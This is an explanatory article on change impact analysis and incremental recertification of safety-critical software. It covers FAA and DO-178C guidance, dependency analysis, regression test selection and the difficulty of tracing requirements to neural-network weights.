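# Change impact analysis and incremental recertification: from safety-critical software to neural networks

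## What is a change impact analysis, and what does it save?

A change impact analysis is a documented study of what a proposed change to a system can affect and what its developers must therefore check again. Makers of aircraft, cars, trains and industrial plant carry one out when they alter software whose failure could injure people. In these industries, someone other than the programmer must accept the software before it enters service, based on a large file of evidence about one particular version. When the version changes, the analysis separates the evidence that still holds from the evidence that the developer must produce again. Approving the changed product on this mixture of old and new evidence is called incremental recertification.

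Suppose that a developer has to correct one number in the flight-control program of an airliner. The program takes the pitch rate that the pilot asks for (how fast the nose should rise or fall), subtracts the rate that the sensors measure, multiplies the difference by a constant K and sends the result to the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. Engineers call such a constant a gain. The aircraft responds to the stick a little slowly, so the developer raises K from 1.2 to 1.4. One line of source code differs. The figures are invented, but the kind of change is ordinary: the US Federal Aviation Administration put gain changes among its examples of software changes in the FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), its instructions to staff on approving airborne software. (The agency cancelled that order, which its register lists as *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), in March 2018 and replaced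 it with a revision, Order 8110.49A.)

### What the authority approved

The certificate covers a baseline, which is one frozen version of the software and its records. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European standard for railway software, defines a baseline as the complete and consistent set of source code, executable files, configuration files, installation scripts and documentation behind a release. Developers also record which compiler and operating system they used so they can rebuild the same version.

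Regulators are strict about what counts as "the same version". Under the FAA's 2003 order, a manufacturer that wanted to sell a part with software identical to that in another manufacturer's approved part could not rely on a bit-by-bit comparison of the two programs alone. It also needed the requirements, design description and source code from the original approval.

Those records form linked layers. The top layer is a requirement, for instance that the aircraft must reach the commanded pitch rate within a set time and without overshooting. The layers below it are the design (here the formula containing K), the code that computes the formula, and the tests, which fly a simulated aircraft and compare its response with the requirement. A trace link is a recorded connection between these layers. The main avionics standard, DO-178C, requires these links in both directions, as Mobility Engineering's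 *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. An engineer can therefore go from a requirement down to its code, or from a line of code up to the requirement it implements.

None of this proves that the program has no faults, and CENELEC acknowledges in its introduction that nobody knows how to prove that for reasonably complex safety-related software. Confidence in the program comes from the evidence, which in the example all concerns the version with K at 1.2. The version with K at 1.4 might also pass every test, but nobody has shown that it does, so even a one-line edit puts the approval in question.

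An intact baseline also makes it possible to go back to the earlier software version, as long as that version and its approval still exist. In November 2025 Airbus ordered an urgent software change on many of its A320-family jets because intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) reported, citing industry sources, that about two-thirds of the affected aircraft would return to the previous software version after a fairly brief grounding.

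### Repeating everything, or testing only the edit

The developer could repeat all the verification, meaning every review, analysis and test that showed the software met its requirements. Software engineers call the testing part of this "retest all". Repeating everything is cautious but expensive, since tests of a flight-control program range from running single modules on a desk computer to flying the real aircraft. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), an interview study of people who work with certification standards in avionics and computer security, records complaints about the cost and duration of recertification. Some security interviewees expected a complete recertification with each major release, and one said that modern development teams may build new versions daily or even hourly.

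Delay is also a safety problem, because the faulty version stays in service while the corrected one waits for a full test campaign. CENELEC notes the same tension for security updates, which operators need quickly but which must still be tested, validated and approved if the software is safety-related.

At the other extreme, the developer tests only the new line. With K at 1.4, the program sends larger commands to the elevators, and the motors that move them may reach their speed limit sooner. A separate safety monitor, which shuts a channel down when its commands look too large, may now trip in ordinary turbulence. Testing the formula alone would not reveal this problem. The monitor is affected but unmodified, and parts like this are the main reason for doing an impact analysis. NASA also warns in its software engineering guidance that a change can upset unrelated parts of a system that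 worked before. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) cites earlier research that counts inadequate impact analysis among the causes of accidents and near-accidents.

### The middle course

Borg and colleagues use a standard definition of change impact analysis, "identifying the potential consequences of a change in a system", or estimating what else must change to accomplish it. They also quote IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, which requires the analysis to determine which software modules the change affects and which earlier safety activities the developer must repeat. In aviation, the scope of the analysis also has two parts, which AIA (2022), the US aerospace manufacturers' association, describes as the direct changes and the areas that nobody proposes to change but that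 the change may affect.

The saving comes from software that the developer has neither changed nor affected. Under the FAA's 2003 order, this software already had an approval basis, and the authority could go on accepting it. To show that a change doesn't affect a part, the developer has to analyze memory, timing, and how control and data pass between parts.

The FAA ruled out line counts and similar metrics for deciding whether a change is minor. But it allowed that a new gain might count as minor if it fell within a range of values that the original tests had covered. So if the developer of the flight-control program had tested K from 1.0 to 1.5, the move to 1.4 could be minor, but if the tests had stopped at 1.3, the same one-line edit could be major. The FAA did not allow this easier route for systems that had run into problems in service, so a developer who changes K because pilots complained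 may not be able to use it.

Good figures on how much the analysis saves are scarce. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (Jones, 2016) describes a tool that works out which tests a code change can affect and reruns only those. Jones tried it on several open-source programs in Ada, a language often chosen for high-integrity software. On one of them, a working server that translates internet names into addresses, the tool cut the number of test runs by 97 per cent. This shows that a careful selection of tests can be very small, but it is not enough to predict the cost of recertifying an airliner's software. The parts of a flight-control program may depend on one another much more tightly than those of an internet server. The figure also counts test runs rather than hours, and leaves out the reviews and analyses that make up much of the work in certified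 software. Jones worked for the company that sells the tool.

The analysis itself takes time. Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India who work on an industrial control system of over a million lines of code. Before committing a change, a developer fills in a form with about a dozen questions, such as which modules the change modifies, which documents need an update and which tests to run again. The company later puts the completed forms into its safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. By the engineers' estimates, each of them does about one analysis a week and spends 50 to 100 hours a year on the work, or 3 to 6 per cent of a 1,700-hour working year. Their estimates for a typical analysis ranged from five minutes to two days. These are recollections from one company, and several interviewees found it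 hard to separate the analysis from the ordinary work of understanding a bug. Even so, the time looks modest compared with repeating everything.

### Verification, validation and coverage

CENELEC defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled, and validation as confirmation that the requirements for a specific intended use have been fulfilled. A test showing that an aircraft reaches the commanded pitch rate in the specified time is verification. If pilots then find that the specified time is too slow for a safe landing in gusts, the aircraft has passed verification but failed validation, because the requirement itself was wrong. Re-verification after a change repeats the verification checks, and some changes call for repeating validation as well.

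Verification also includes more than testing. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by a test-tool supplier, divides it into review of the plans, design and trace links; testing against the requirements; and analysis where tests would be inconclusive or too expensive.

Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code. Suppose a program switches to a different gain if the airspeed is low and the flaps are up.

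- Statement coverage requires that every line runs at least once. One test, with low airspeed and flaps up, runs the line that switches the gain.
- Decision coverage requires that the whole condition comes out true in one test and false in another, so it takes two tests.
- Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests in which each part of the condition changes the outcome by itself. Here that takes three: both parts true, then only the airspeed low, then only the flaps up.

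Avionics developers need statement coverage for software whose failure would have major consequences, decision coverage as well if the consequences would be hazardous, and also modified condition/decision coverage if they would be catastrophic. Measuring coverage reveals code that no test has run. It gives no evidence that a constant K has the right value, because the tests run the same lines whether K is 1.2, 1.4 or 140.

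### Assurance levels and the people who approve

The worse a failure would be, the more evidence a developer must provide. Each industry expresses this as an assurance level, but the lettering differs, so A is the strictest level for aircraft and the least strict of the four for cars.

| Industry and standard | Grades, lightest to strictest | What sets the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Avionics, DO-178C | E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the failure that the software could cause or contribute to |
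| Cars, ISO 26262 | ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity of injury, how often the driving situation arises, and how well the driver could control it |
| Railways, EN 50716 | Basic Integrity, SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | Risk that a software failure would create in the whole system |

ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level and SIL for safety integrity level. For railways, CENELEC requires the same techniques for SIL 1 as for SIL 2, and the same for SIL 3 as for SIL 4. In avionics, the level also affects what counts as part of the approved design. Under the FAA's guidance on the current standard, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the approved design includes the source code and design description at the higher levels but not at level D.

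Who gives approval also differs by industry. In American aviation, approval comes from an FAA certification office or an industry engineer with authority delegated by the FAA. On European railways, an assessor from outside the project team judges the software from SIL 1 upwards, and may work for the supplier, the customer or a third party. A separate validator on the project must state whether they agree with the release, and at SIL 3 and 4 must not report to the project manager. ISO 26262 leaves car makers to arrange their own assessment, with more independence at higher safety integrity levels.

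### Neural networks and their weights

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a large set of numbers rather than from written rules. For example, a network might take a camera image and estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of the runway. Its inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a separate number, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the numbers w and b are the weights. The results feed the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces the estimate. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has about a million weights. The code that does the arithmetic is short and could equally well run a network that recognises faces, since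 only the weights make this one a runway estimator.

A training procedure produces the weights from choices the developer makes: the examples, the shape of the network and the step size. Training usually starts from random weights and a set of images for which the developer knows the true distance. The computer runs some images through the network and calculates the error L, a single number that measures how far the estimates are from the truth. For each weight, it then works out how L would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces L. The new w is the old w minus η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many thousands of times. Retraining, including fine-tuning on a small set of new images, uses the same procedure and changes practically every weight unless the developer freezes part of the network.

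Like K, a weight is a number that multiplies an input, but an engineer can name the requirement that K serves and the tests that check it, and nobody can do this for one weight among a million. The accuracy of the runway estimate depends on all the weights together. If a developer recorded a link from every requirement to every weight, each analysis would end in "retest all" and save nothing. Structural coverage doesn't help either, since a handful of images will run every line of the arithmetic whatever the weights are. It is an open question whether a method built on trace links can work where no link leads from a requirement to a weight, and what could replace it if it can't.

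## How do engineers work out what a change can affect?

Engineers follow an edit's possible effects outward, first along the recorded trace links and then along routes that no link records. Suppose a flight-control program has 60 tests, each of which checks one module (a separately written part of the program) on a test bench. Module M3 turns the pilot's request into a command for the elevators, using the formula with the gain K. In service the elevators tremble slightly because M3 passes on every small fluctuation in the pitch-rate sensor's readings. The developer adds a filter to M3 that replaces each sensor reading with the average of the last eight. M3's requirement does not change.

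### The baseline and the list of edits

Engineers first identify the approved baseline they will change. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recommends adding a summary of the changes, the problem reports they should resolve and any new functions. The list also covers changes to tools, processors, configuration data and working procedures, so it includes a new compiler version even if the source code is unchanged.

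Engineers find the code edits by comparing the old and new files. The tool that Jones describes for Ada programs also sorts the edits by location. An edit may be inside one function, in the body of a package (Ada's word for a module), or in the package's specification, the part that other packages can see. New code inside a function matters to whatever runs that function, while a new specification can matter to every package that refers to it. In the example, the only edit is in the body of M3, and the module still reads and writes the same variables.

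### Following the trace links

An engineer follows the links from M3 up to its requirement, then down to the six tests that check that requirement. All six must run again. If the developer had also changed the requirement, some of the tests might have the wrong expected results, and the engineer would have to correct or discard them.

A link can also go out of date. It records that one version of the code implements one version of the requirement, so when either changes, somebody has to confirm that the link still holds. *Reducing Re-Verification Effort by Requirement-based Change Management* (Oertel and Rettberg) proposes that developers keep links under version control, as they do code. An edit then makes every verification result connected with the edited item "suspect" until someone repeats the check. If the repeated check fails, an engineer changes one of the items it concerns, which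 makes further results suspect. Once every check passes, the team can declare a new baseline.

Links alone aren't enough to work out what a change can affect, for reasons Oertel and Rettberg also give. A link shows that two items are related, but not whether a particular change to one matters to the other. A tool that only follows links therefore flags every neighbour, and engineers have to examine each one by hand. Links also don't show where to stop looking, since a change to one component often forces changes in others.

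### Routes that the links miss

Trace links connect requirements, code and tests, so they can miss effects that spread through the running program. The most obvious way this happens is through data coupling, where one part depends on another through shared data. M5, which drives the elevator motors, and M6, the safety monitor described earlier, both read M3's command. Each has its own requirement, so no link from M3's requirement leads to either, yet the filter could disrupt both. Because an average of old readings lags behind the aircraft's motion, M3 may correct a disturbance late and then need a larger command, which could trip the monitor. To find such couplings, engineers list every variable, message and memory location that M3 writes and search for every part that reads it.

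Control coupling is one part's influence over whether and when another runs. Suppose that, unlike in the example, M3 raised a flag while the filter collected its first eight readings, and the autopilot waited for the flag to drop before starting. The filter would then delay the autopilot even though the autopilot's calculations used no number from M3. The FAA's 2017 recommendations treat data coupling and control coupling as separate, necessary analyses because they differ in type and purpose. Both analyses depend on the designers having specified the interfaces and dependencies between components. If they didn't, an engineer has to reconstruct them from the code.

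Two parts can also affect each other without exchanging data if they run on the same processor. M3 shares a 10-millisecond slice of processor time with M8, which writes fault records for the maintenance crew. Before the change, M3 needed 4 milliseconds and M8 needed 5. The filter adds 2, so together they now need 11, and M8 may not finish in time. Four tests check M8's timing.

A change can also affect other code through memory. The filter has to store eight readings, which leaves less room for everything else and can shift the addresses of other variables. If some module has always written one value past the end of a list, that value may have landed in unused memory for years, but after the edit it may overwrite a variable that another module needs.

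A change of tool or hardware can affect the whole program at once. A compiler translates source code into the instructions that the processor runs, and a new version or a different optimisation setting can produce different instructions from the same source. The FAA's 2003 order also required a change impact analysis for changes to qualified tools, which are tools whose output developers rely on without fully checking it. A new processor may be faster on average but slower in the worst case. Oertel and Rettberg mention that after a change, one component may heat its neighbours so much that they need extra cooling. The FAA's order gave avionics developers a list of analyses covering most of these ways a change can spread.

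### Sorting the parts

With the routes in hand, the engineers can put each part into one of three groups.

| Part | Group | Reason | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | Modified | Contains the new filter | 6 |
| M5 | Affected but unmodified | Reads M3's command | 5 |
| M6 | Affected but unmodified | Reads M3's command | 7 |
| M8 | Affected but unmodified | Shares M3's time slice | 4 |
| All others | Unaffected | No route leads to them from M3 | 0 |

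The developer reruns 22 of the 60 tests and keeps the old results of the other 38. The effects stop at M5, M6 and M8 because no other module depends on them. M5 commands the motors, M6 operates a cut-off relay, and M8 writes records that people read on the ground.

Some standards sort elements into categories that determine the work required. According to *ARP4754B Explained*, a page by the requirements-tool supplier Jama Software, the aircraft-systems guideline ARP4754B assigns each element to one of four categories: unmodified and unaffected, affected, modified, or new. One case covered by the FAA's 2003 order was older software that a developer modified and moved to an aircraft certified under a newer standard. The modified parts had to meet the newer standard's structural coverage requirements. Affected but unchanged parts might be exempt, but the developer still had to test the functions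 concerned against their requirements and run integration tests of the data and control coupling with other components.

Now suppose that the link from M3 to M6 is missing, perhaps because nobody recorded that M6 reads the command from shared memory. The engineers then select only 15 of the 22 tests they need (6, 5 and 4) and skip the 7 for M6, the safety monitor. All 15 may pass, and the results would not reveal the omission, because M6 is in the unaffected group and its old passes are still on file. A surplus link, by contrast, would only lead to a few unnecessary tests.

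### The dependency graph

This sorting relies on a dependency graph, a diagram in which each part of the program is a point and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first part can influence the second. The affected set consists of the edited parts and everything you can reach from them by following arrows. For example, if M3 were edited, and M3 influenced M5 and M5 influenced another part, M9, then M9 would be in the set too.

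Jones finds the set with a work list, a standard method in computing. The list starts with the edited part. The program repeatedly takes a part off the list, adds it to the set, and puts on the list every part its arrows lead to that is not already in the set. When the list is empty, the set is complete. In the example, the list starts with M3. Removing M3 puts M5, M6 and M8 on the list, and removing those adds nothing more to it. The method also finishes when modules influence one another in a circle, because no part enters the set twice.

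Choosing the tests takes one more step. Write A for the affected set and covers(t) for the parts that test t runs. The tests to repeat are

T′ = { t : covers(t) and A have at least one part in common }.

Which tests must run again depends on the direction of the dependency. If package C changes, a package that calls C may behave differently, so the tests that reach C through the caller must run again. Changing C doesn't alter the code of the packages it calls, but C may now use them in a new way. Jones doesn't rerun those packages' own tests, reasoning that the tests of C already exercise the new use. This is reasonable as long as the tests of C are thorough.

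Identifying dependencies correctly is harder than tracing a change through them. A static analysis reads the source code without running it and includes every dependency that the text allows. A dynamic analysis records what happens while the tests run. It finds fewer dependencies, but it misses any that no test exercised. Jones combines the two. In one of his examples, function Foo in package A calls function Bar in package B. The static part of his analysis finds only that A refers to B's specification, so it would not connect Foo with an edit inside B's body. Once a test of Foo has run, the record shows that it passed through Bar, and the tool can add the missing dependency.

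Program slicing applies the same idea to single statements. A forward slice contains every statement that a given statement can influence, and a backward slice contains every statement that can influence a given result. Take these four lines:

```
1  error = wanted - measured
2  command = K * error
3  cycles = cycles + 1
4  if command > limit then alarm = true
```

The forward slice from line 2 contains lines 2 and 4, because the command decides whether the alarm goes off. The backward slice of the alarm contains lines 1, 2 and 4. Line 3 is in neither slice, so a test that checks only the cycle counter need not run again when K changes. A graph of whole modules would treat all four lines as one node, so engineers using it would rerun that test too.

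Analysis at this finer level of detail is less certain. Many programs write to memory through pointers, variables that hold an address, and the program text often doesn't show which address a pointer will hold. A cautious slicer must then assume that the write could change any of several variables, which makes the slice larger. Jones warns that static slicing can end in "retest all", while an analysis based only on recorded runs can leave out tests that matter.

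### Safe test selection

Regression test selection means choosing which existing tests to repeat after a change. A regression is something that worked before the change and no longer does. Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), define a selection as safe if it includes every test in the existing suite that can reveal a fault in the modified program. Software that passes a safe selection may still contain faults that no test in the suite can reveal. The new filter also needs new tests in addition to the 22, for example of its behaviour before it has eight readings.

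One method of choosing which tests to rerun after a change compares the control flow graphs of the old and new versions. A control flow graph has a point for each statement and an arrow to each statement that can run next. The tool first runs the tests on the old version and records which arrows each test follows. It then traces the two graphs side by side from the entry point until the next statements differ. There it selects every test that followed that arrow in the old version, and goes no further down that path.

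One of Rothermel and Harrold's examples is a small procedure that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1 (which should give an error) and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. A programmer adds a statement to the error-handling branch and mistakenly deletes one from the loop that reads the numbers. Their method selects the second and third tests and leaves out the first, which reaches neither change. They say many earlier methods would have missed one of the two selected tests.

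In an earlier paper, Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, set out the assumptions that make such a selection safe:

- The old program finished every test and gave the correct output.
- The developer can tell which tests are obsolete, because their input or expected output no longer fits the specification.
- When the new version runs a test, everything that could influence the output, apart from the program's code, is the same as it was for the old version.

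Once the obsolete tests are removed, every remaining test passed on the old program and should produce the same output on the new one, so a test can fail only if its output changes. If everything else is held constant, the output can change only if the test runs new or modified code, or used to run code that has since been deleted. A method that selects all such tests will therefore select every test that fails. It may also select tests that pass, which is unavoidable because no procedure can work out in general exactly which tests will reveal faults.

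The third assumption is the weak one. Rothermel and Harrold point out that when a program moves to a computer with less memory, a test can fail without touching an edited line. They also list difficulties with timing, interactions with the outside world and programs that don't behave identically on every run. The difficulty with M8 is timing. Suppose its four timing tests run M8 beside a dummy that uses up M3's old 4 milliseconds. None of them runs a line of the filter, so a selection based on code would skip all four. Only the timing analysis would show that they need rerunning, and someone must also lengthen the dummy's running time to 6 milliseconds for the results to be valid.

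Safety in this sense requires running every test that goes through the edited code. Running just one would be much quicker, but Rothermel and Harrold's 1997 experiments show how easily it could miss a fault. They used seven small C programs, of 141 to 512 lines, in 132 versions with deliberately planted faults. In one version of a text-replacement program, 4,658 of the 5,542 tests ran the edited code, but only 3 revealed the fault. A developer who picked one of the 4,658 at random would have had a 0.064 per cent chance of finding it.

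The savings varied widely. On the seven small programs, the safe method selected 55.6 per cent of the tests on average, and 93.6 per cent for one of them, a scheduler. On a larger program, part of an internet game with about 49,000 lines and 1,035 tests, it selected an average of 4.8 per cent over five real modified versions. This saved between 4 hours 39 minutes and 5 hours 37 minutes in each round of testing, although part of the analysis time was estimated because the tools could handle only 85 per cent of the program. The game waits for a command and calls the routines for it, so most tests never run the code changed by a given edit. A flight-control program runs nearly all its modules many times a second, so almost any test of the whole program would run M3. Selecting tests by the code they run would then skip few tests other than those of separate modules.

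### Partitions and fixed interfaces

Designers can remove arrows from the graph before any change takes place by partitioning the software. A partition is an enforced boundary that stops one program from disturbing another's memory or processor time. Typically the operating system gives each partition its own area of memory and its own window of time, and the hardware blocks any attempt to write outside the area. If M8 had its own partition and the filter made M3 too slow, M3 would run out of time in its own window without affecting M8. The arrow from M3 to M8 would disappear, and the developer would rerun 18 tests instead of 22. The arrows to M5 and M6 would remain, because those modules have to read the command whichever partition they are in.

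The saving depends on the barrier, so engineers need evidence that the barrier works. The FAA's 2003 order applied this most strictly to user-modifiable software, which an airline may alter within set limits without going back to the authority. The barrier protecting the rest of the system had to meet the assurance level set by the worst failure the system could cause. It had to withstand any change to the modifiable software or failure of it, and could not rely on the airline's staff to keep it working. If the barrier met these requirements, the authority didn't need to review the airline's later changes.

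The limits on what may cross the barrier can be hard to state. The order discusses software in which the airline may adjust several trim values, or tuning constants, at once. Testing each value separately over its full range was generally not enough, because the values can interact. There are usually too many combinations to test them all, so the developer had to verify particular sets of values, and the airline could choose only from those sets.

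A fixed interface can also stop a change from spreading. Oertel and Rettberg ask that every requirement describe what a component does at its boundary, without reference to its inner workings. If an edited component still meets its requirement, its neighbours still receive what their own verification assumed, and the engineers can stop there. If it doesn't, the engineers have to change the requirement and check whether the parts together still satisfy the requirement one level up.

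Time budgets illustrate this. A system must respond within 100 milliseconds, and its three components have budgets of 30, 20 and 40, which add up to 90. The first component turns out to need 50, which raises the total to 110 and breaks the limit. But the third component consists of two pieces with budgets of 20 and 10, so its budget can shrink from 40 to 30, which brings the total back to 100. The engineers have changed two numbers in the requirements and no further code.

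For requirements in a formal language, a computer can do this check. Each requirement accepts certain traces (possible sequences of events over time) and rules out the others. Write Tₐ(r) for the traces that requirement r accepts. A requirement r is correctly split into r₁ to rₙ if

Tₐ(r₁) ∩ … ∩ Tₐ(rₙ) ⊆ Tₐ(r),

which means that any behaviour allowed by all the parts is also allowed by the whole. On an anti-lock braking system, Oertel and Rettberg's prototype saved more than 80 per cent of the verification activities for some changes. They say themselves that this is one test platform and that firm figures would need more systems.

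A fixed interface protects neighbours only against effects its requirement covers. Suppose M3's requirement limited the size of the command, and M6 had passed its tests for every command within the limit. Engineers might then skip M6's seven tests, provided M3 still kept to the limit. But if M6 also relied on the command arriving promptly, and no requirement covered delay, the filter would pass the check and still disrupt the monitor. Oertel and Rettberg's method covers only function and timing, and leaves engineers to add other effects, such as heat, where they matter to the system.

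### Few dependencies, and visible ones

Change impact analysis relies on dependencies being sparse, meaning that most parts of a program influence only a few others, and on engineers being able to find those dependencies by inspecting the program. If M3 influenced every module, the analysis would be correct but useless, because the developer would still have to run all 60 tests.

Ordinary software often meets the assumption that dependencies are sparse. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a study of 13,961 sets of changes to open-source software in which only about 8 to 17 per cent of the tests were relevant to a typical change. By contrast, the dependencies of the runway estimator from the previous section are easy to find but not sparse.

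How well inspection reveals dependencies depends on the programming language. In Python, a function can receive an object of any type, so the text of a call often doesn't determine which code will run. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with a leading tool that draws call graphs (diagrams of which function calls which) from Python source. It failed on 11 of 50 projects, and on the other 39 it found only 49 per cent of the calls recorded while the programs ran. Their own tool, NameRTS, assumes that a name may refer to anything in the project with that name, instead of identifying the exact function. This produces too many dependencies, so NameRTS then removes some of them using records of earlier test runs and the context in which the name appears.

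In a trial on 500 real changes to ten Python projects, NameRTS, a tool that selects which tests to run after a change, skipped about 70 per cent of the test files. Its selections were checked against a record of which test files actually ran the altered code, and they included every affected file for all but two of the changes (99.6 per cent). An existing tool that tracks dependencies between whole files did this for only 76.6 per cent. These are good results for everyday development, where the next full test run will probably catch a miss. In certified software there may be no later full run before the product enters service, so a developer who relied on such a tool would have to show that misses like those two could not happen. Developers of safety-critical software make this easier by using more restrictive languages such as Ada and by forbidding constructs that hide which code will run.

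## How much re-verification does a change to avionics software require?

DO-178C requires developers to re-verify whatever a change touches or affects, but it doesn't specify how many tests to run. The amount of work depends on the impact analysis, the assurance level, and whether the change alters the program's code or only a value that the code reads. The question comes up on most projects because most aviation software projects are derivatives of existing systems and entirely new avionics are rare, according to *Software Reuse*, a handbook chapter on avionics.

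### Section 12.1: previously developed software

Section 12.1 of DO-178C, on previously developed software, sets the rules for changes. For an ordinary modification, the developer first checks whether the change alters how the system safety assessment ranks the failures the system could cause. The developer then finds the affected area by following trace links, data flow, control flow and timing. That area has to meet the same verification objectives as new software of the same level.

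Section 12.1 also applies when the code is unchanged, for example when software moves to another aircraft. The FAA's 2003 order gave the example of an air data computer, which calculates airspeed and altitude from air pressure. An approval for piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet may not hold for a corporate jet at 50,000 feet. The FAA expected new assurance for the jet because the computer would operate in such different conditions.

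A change of compiler may invalidate test results from the old executable program. After a change of processor, the developer has to repeat the tests run on the old hardware. Reviews that compared the requirements with one another can stand, since they never depended on the processor.

A change can also raise the required assurance level. Suppose an authority approved display software at level C, and a new cockpit function will rely on it so heavily that a failure would be hazardous, which calls for level B. The developer has to add the extra evidence that level B requires, such as decision coverage, and may have to reconstruct missing design documents from the code. DO-178C calls this upgrading the development baseline, and it can cost far more than the edit that prompted it.

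### The route in the FAA's circular

The FAA sets out the steps in paragraph 9.b of AC 20-115D, its 2017 guidance on the current standard, DO-178C. The circular is not a regulation, and a developer may propose another way to show compliance, but one who adopts the circular must follow it in all applicable respects. Paragraph 9.b applies to software approved under an earlier edition: DO-178 (1982), DO-178A (1985) or DO-178B (1992). For software approved under DO-178C, the developer goes directly to section 12.1 of that standard.

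1. Assess the service history. The developer looks for safety-related problems in service, open problem reports and airworthiness directives (compulsory orders to correct an unsafe condition), and plans how to resolve every related software deficiency. If auditors have found faults in the development process, the developer corrects those before touching the software.
2. Check the level. The developer compares the old assurance level with the one the new installation needs. DO-178A had three numbered levels, and its Level 2 now satisfies levels B, C and D but not A. If the old level is too low, the developer has to upgrade the baseline.
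3. Analyse the impact. If the software needs modifying, the developer identifies the changes and carries out one or more of the analyses in section 12.1. If it doesn't, the original approval can serve for the new installation.
4. Verify what the analysis indicates.
5. Report. The developer summarises the analysis either in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which sets out how the project will comply, or in the Software Accomplishment Summary, which records what the project did.

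The amount of re-verification depends almost entirely on the third step. The FAA does not prescribe which analyses to use or how deep they must go.

The developer must also decide which edition of DO-178 governs the change. The FAA allows the original edition on three conditions. The developer must have maintained the old plans, processes and tools and still be able to use them. The FAA must already have accepted, on an earlier project, any process that uses certain newer techniques, such as formal methods (mathematical proofs about software). And the developer must not intend to claim that the product satisfies DO-178C. If any of these conditions fails, the developer has to bring every process up to DO-178C, including tool qualification, before making even a one-line change. The developer may then declare the whole program equivalent to DO-178C, including the unmodified parts.

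EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives nearly the same guidance. Its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) matches the American circular almost paragraph for paragraph. ED-12 is the European name for DO-178.

### Ten analyses and four warning margins

The FAA used to give more specific guidance. Chapter 11 of its 2003 order listed ten analyses for a developer to consider when judging a software change.

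| Analysis | What the developer examines |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Which requirements, design, code and tests the change touches, and which tests to repeat, alter or write |
| Memory margin | Whether enough spare memory remains |
| Timing margin | Whether every task still finishes in time, with some time to spare |
| Data flow | Changes in the data that components exchange |
| Control flow | Changes in how components start, stop or delay one another |
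| Input/output | Load on the data buses, memory access and links to hardware |
| Development environment and process | New compiler versions, compiler options or other tools |
| Operational characteristics | New gains, filters, limits or ways of handling faults |
| Certification maintenance requirements | Whether mechanics need new or different compulsory checks |
| Partitioning | Whether the barriers between programs still hold |

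The FAA added that the list was not exhaustive and that the analysis could be brief for a simple change to less critical software. The repeated tests could range from module and bench tests to simulator tests and flights of the real aircraft.

The same chapter gave examples of changes that could harm safety. Many called for judgement, such as a change that gives the pilots more work or alters a warning. Four came with figures:

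- less than 5 per cent of memory remains spare;
- less than 10 per cent of processor time remains spare, or the margin is unpredictable;
- less than 5 per cent of input/output capacity remains spare;
- the change disturbs data and control coupling so much that the developer must redo more than half of the coverage analysis.

In the earlier filter example, M3 and M8 used 9 milliseconds of their shared 10-millisecond slice before the change, which left exactly 10 per cent spare. Any increase in either module's running time would take the margin below the FAA's figure, even if both modules still finished in time. The spare time matters because estimates of the longest possible running time can be wrong, and later changes will need some of it too.

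The FAA offered the figures as examples and did not derive them. A program with 4 per cent of its memory free may be safe, and one with 6 per cent free may still fail if it needs a lot of memory in rare conditions. In practice, a developer whose change went below one of the figures had to explain why it was still safe, and would have found it hard to call the change minor.

### What remains of that guidance

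Under Chapter 10 of the 2003 order, parts that were affected but unmodified might need only tests of their functions and coupling, without new structural coverage. This makes sense because the tests of an unmodified part exercise the same lines and decisions as before. The part may now receive different data or run at a different time, and coupling tests examine those changes.

The order no longer contains either chapter. The FAA's April 2017 edition still listed both in its table of contents. In the March 2018 revision, Order 8110.49A, the FAA deleted chapters 5 to 16, explaining that other documents now covered their topics or that it had removed the topics. It named two such documents, AC 20-115D and AC 00-69, both from July 2017.

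AC 00-69 is much shorter, and the FAA describes its contents as best practices, "not intended as guidance". Besides the items described earlier, such as tools and configuration data, the analysis should cover changes to the software level, interfaces, requirements, design and code. For each item that applies, the developer describes the impact and identifies the work needed to keep satisfying DO-178 and the requirements for safe operation.

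Neither document carries over the ten headings or the four figures. Some of the ten remain in section 12.1 itself, which includes timing, data flow and control flow among the ways to find the affected area. The memory and timing percentages no longer have any official standing, though a developer may still use them as an internal rule. An authority can no longer cite the old list as FAA policy, but it is still a more helpful checklist than its replacement for an engineer who has never done an impact analysis.

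### Major and minor changes

Aviation law classifies changes as major or minor, which determines how closely the authority examines them. The European rules, reproduced with guidance in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, define a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on mass, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The American definition is much the same.

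Under the FAA's 2003 order, a company could write its own procedure for classifying changes and ask the FAA to approve it. A company without an approved procedure had to tell the FAA about each planned change and propose classifying it as major or minor. For a major change, the FAA or its delegate reviewed the plan, or a summary of the impact analysis, and checked the record of the results. A minor change could proceed without that review once the FAA agreed that it was minor. Until then, the company was not to install the new version on flying aircraft.

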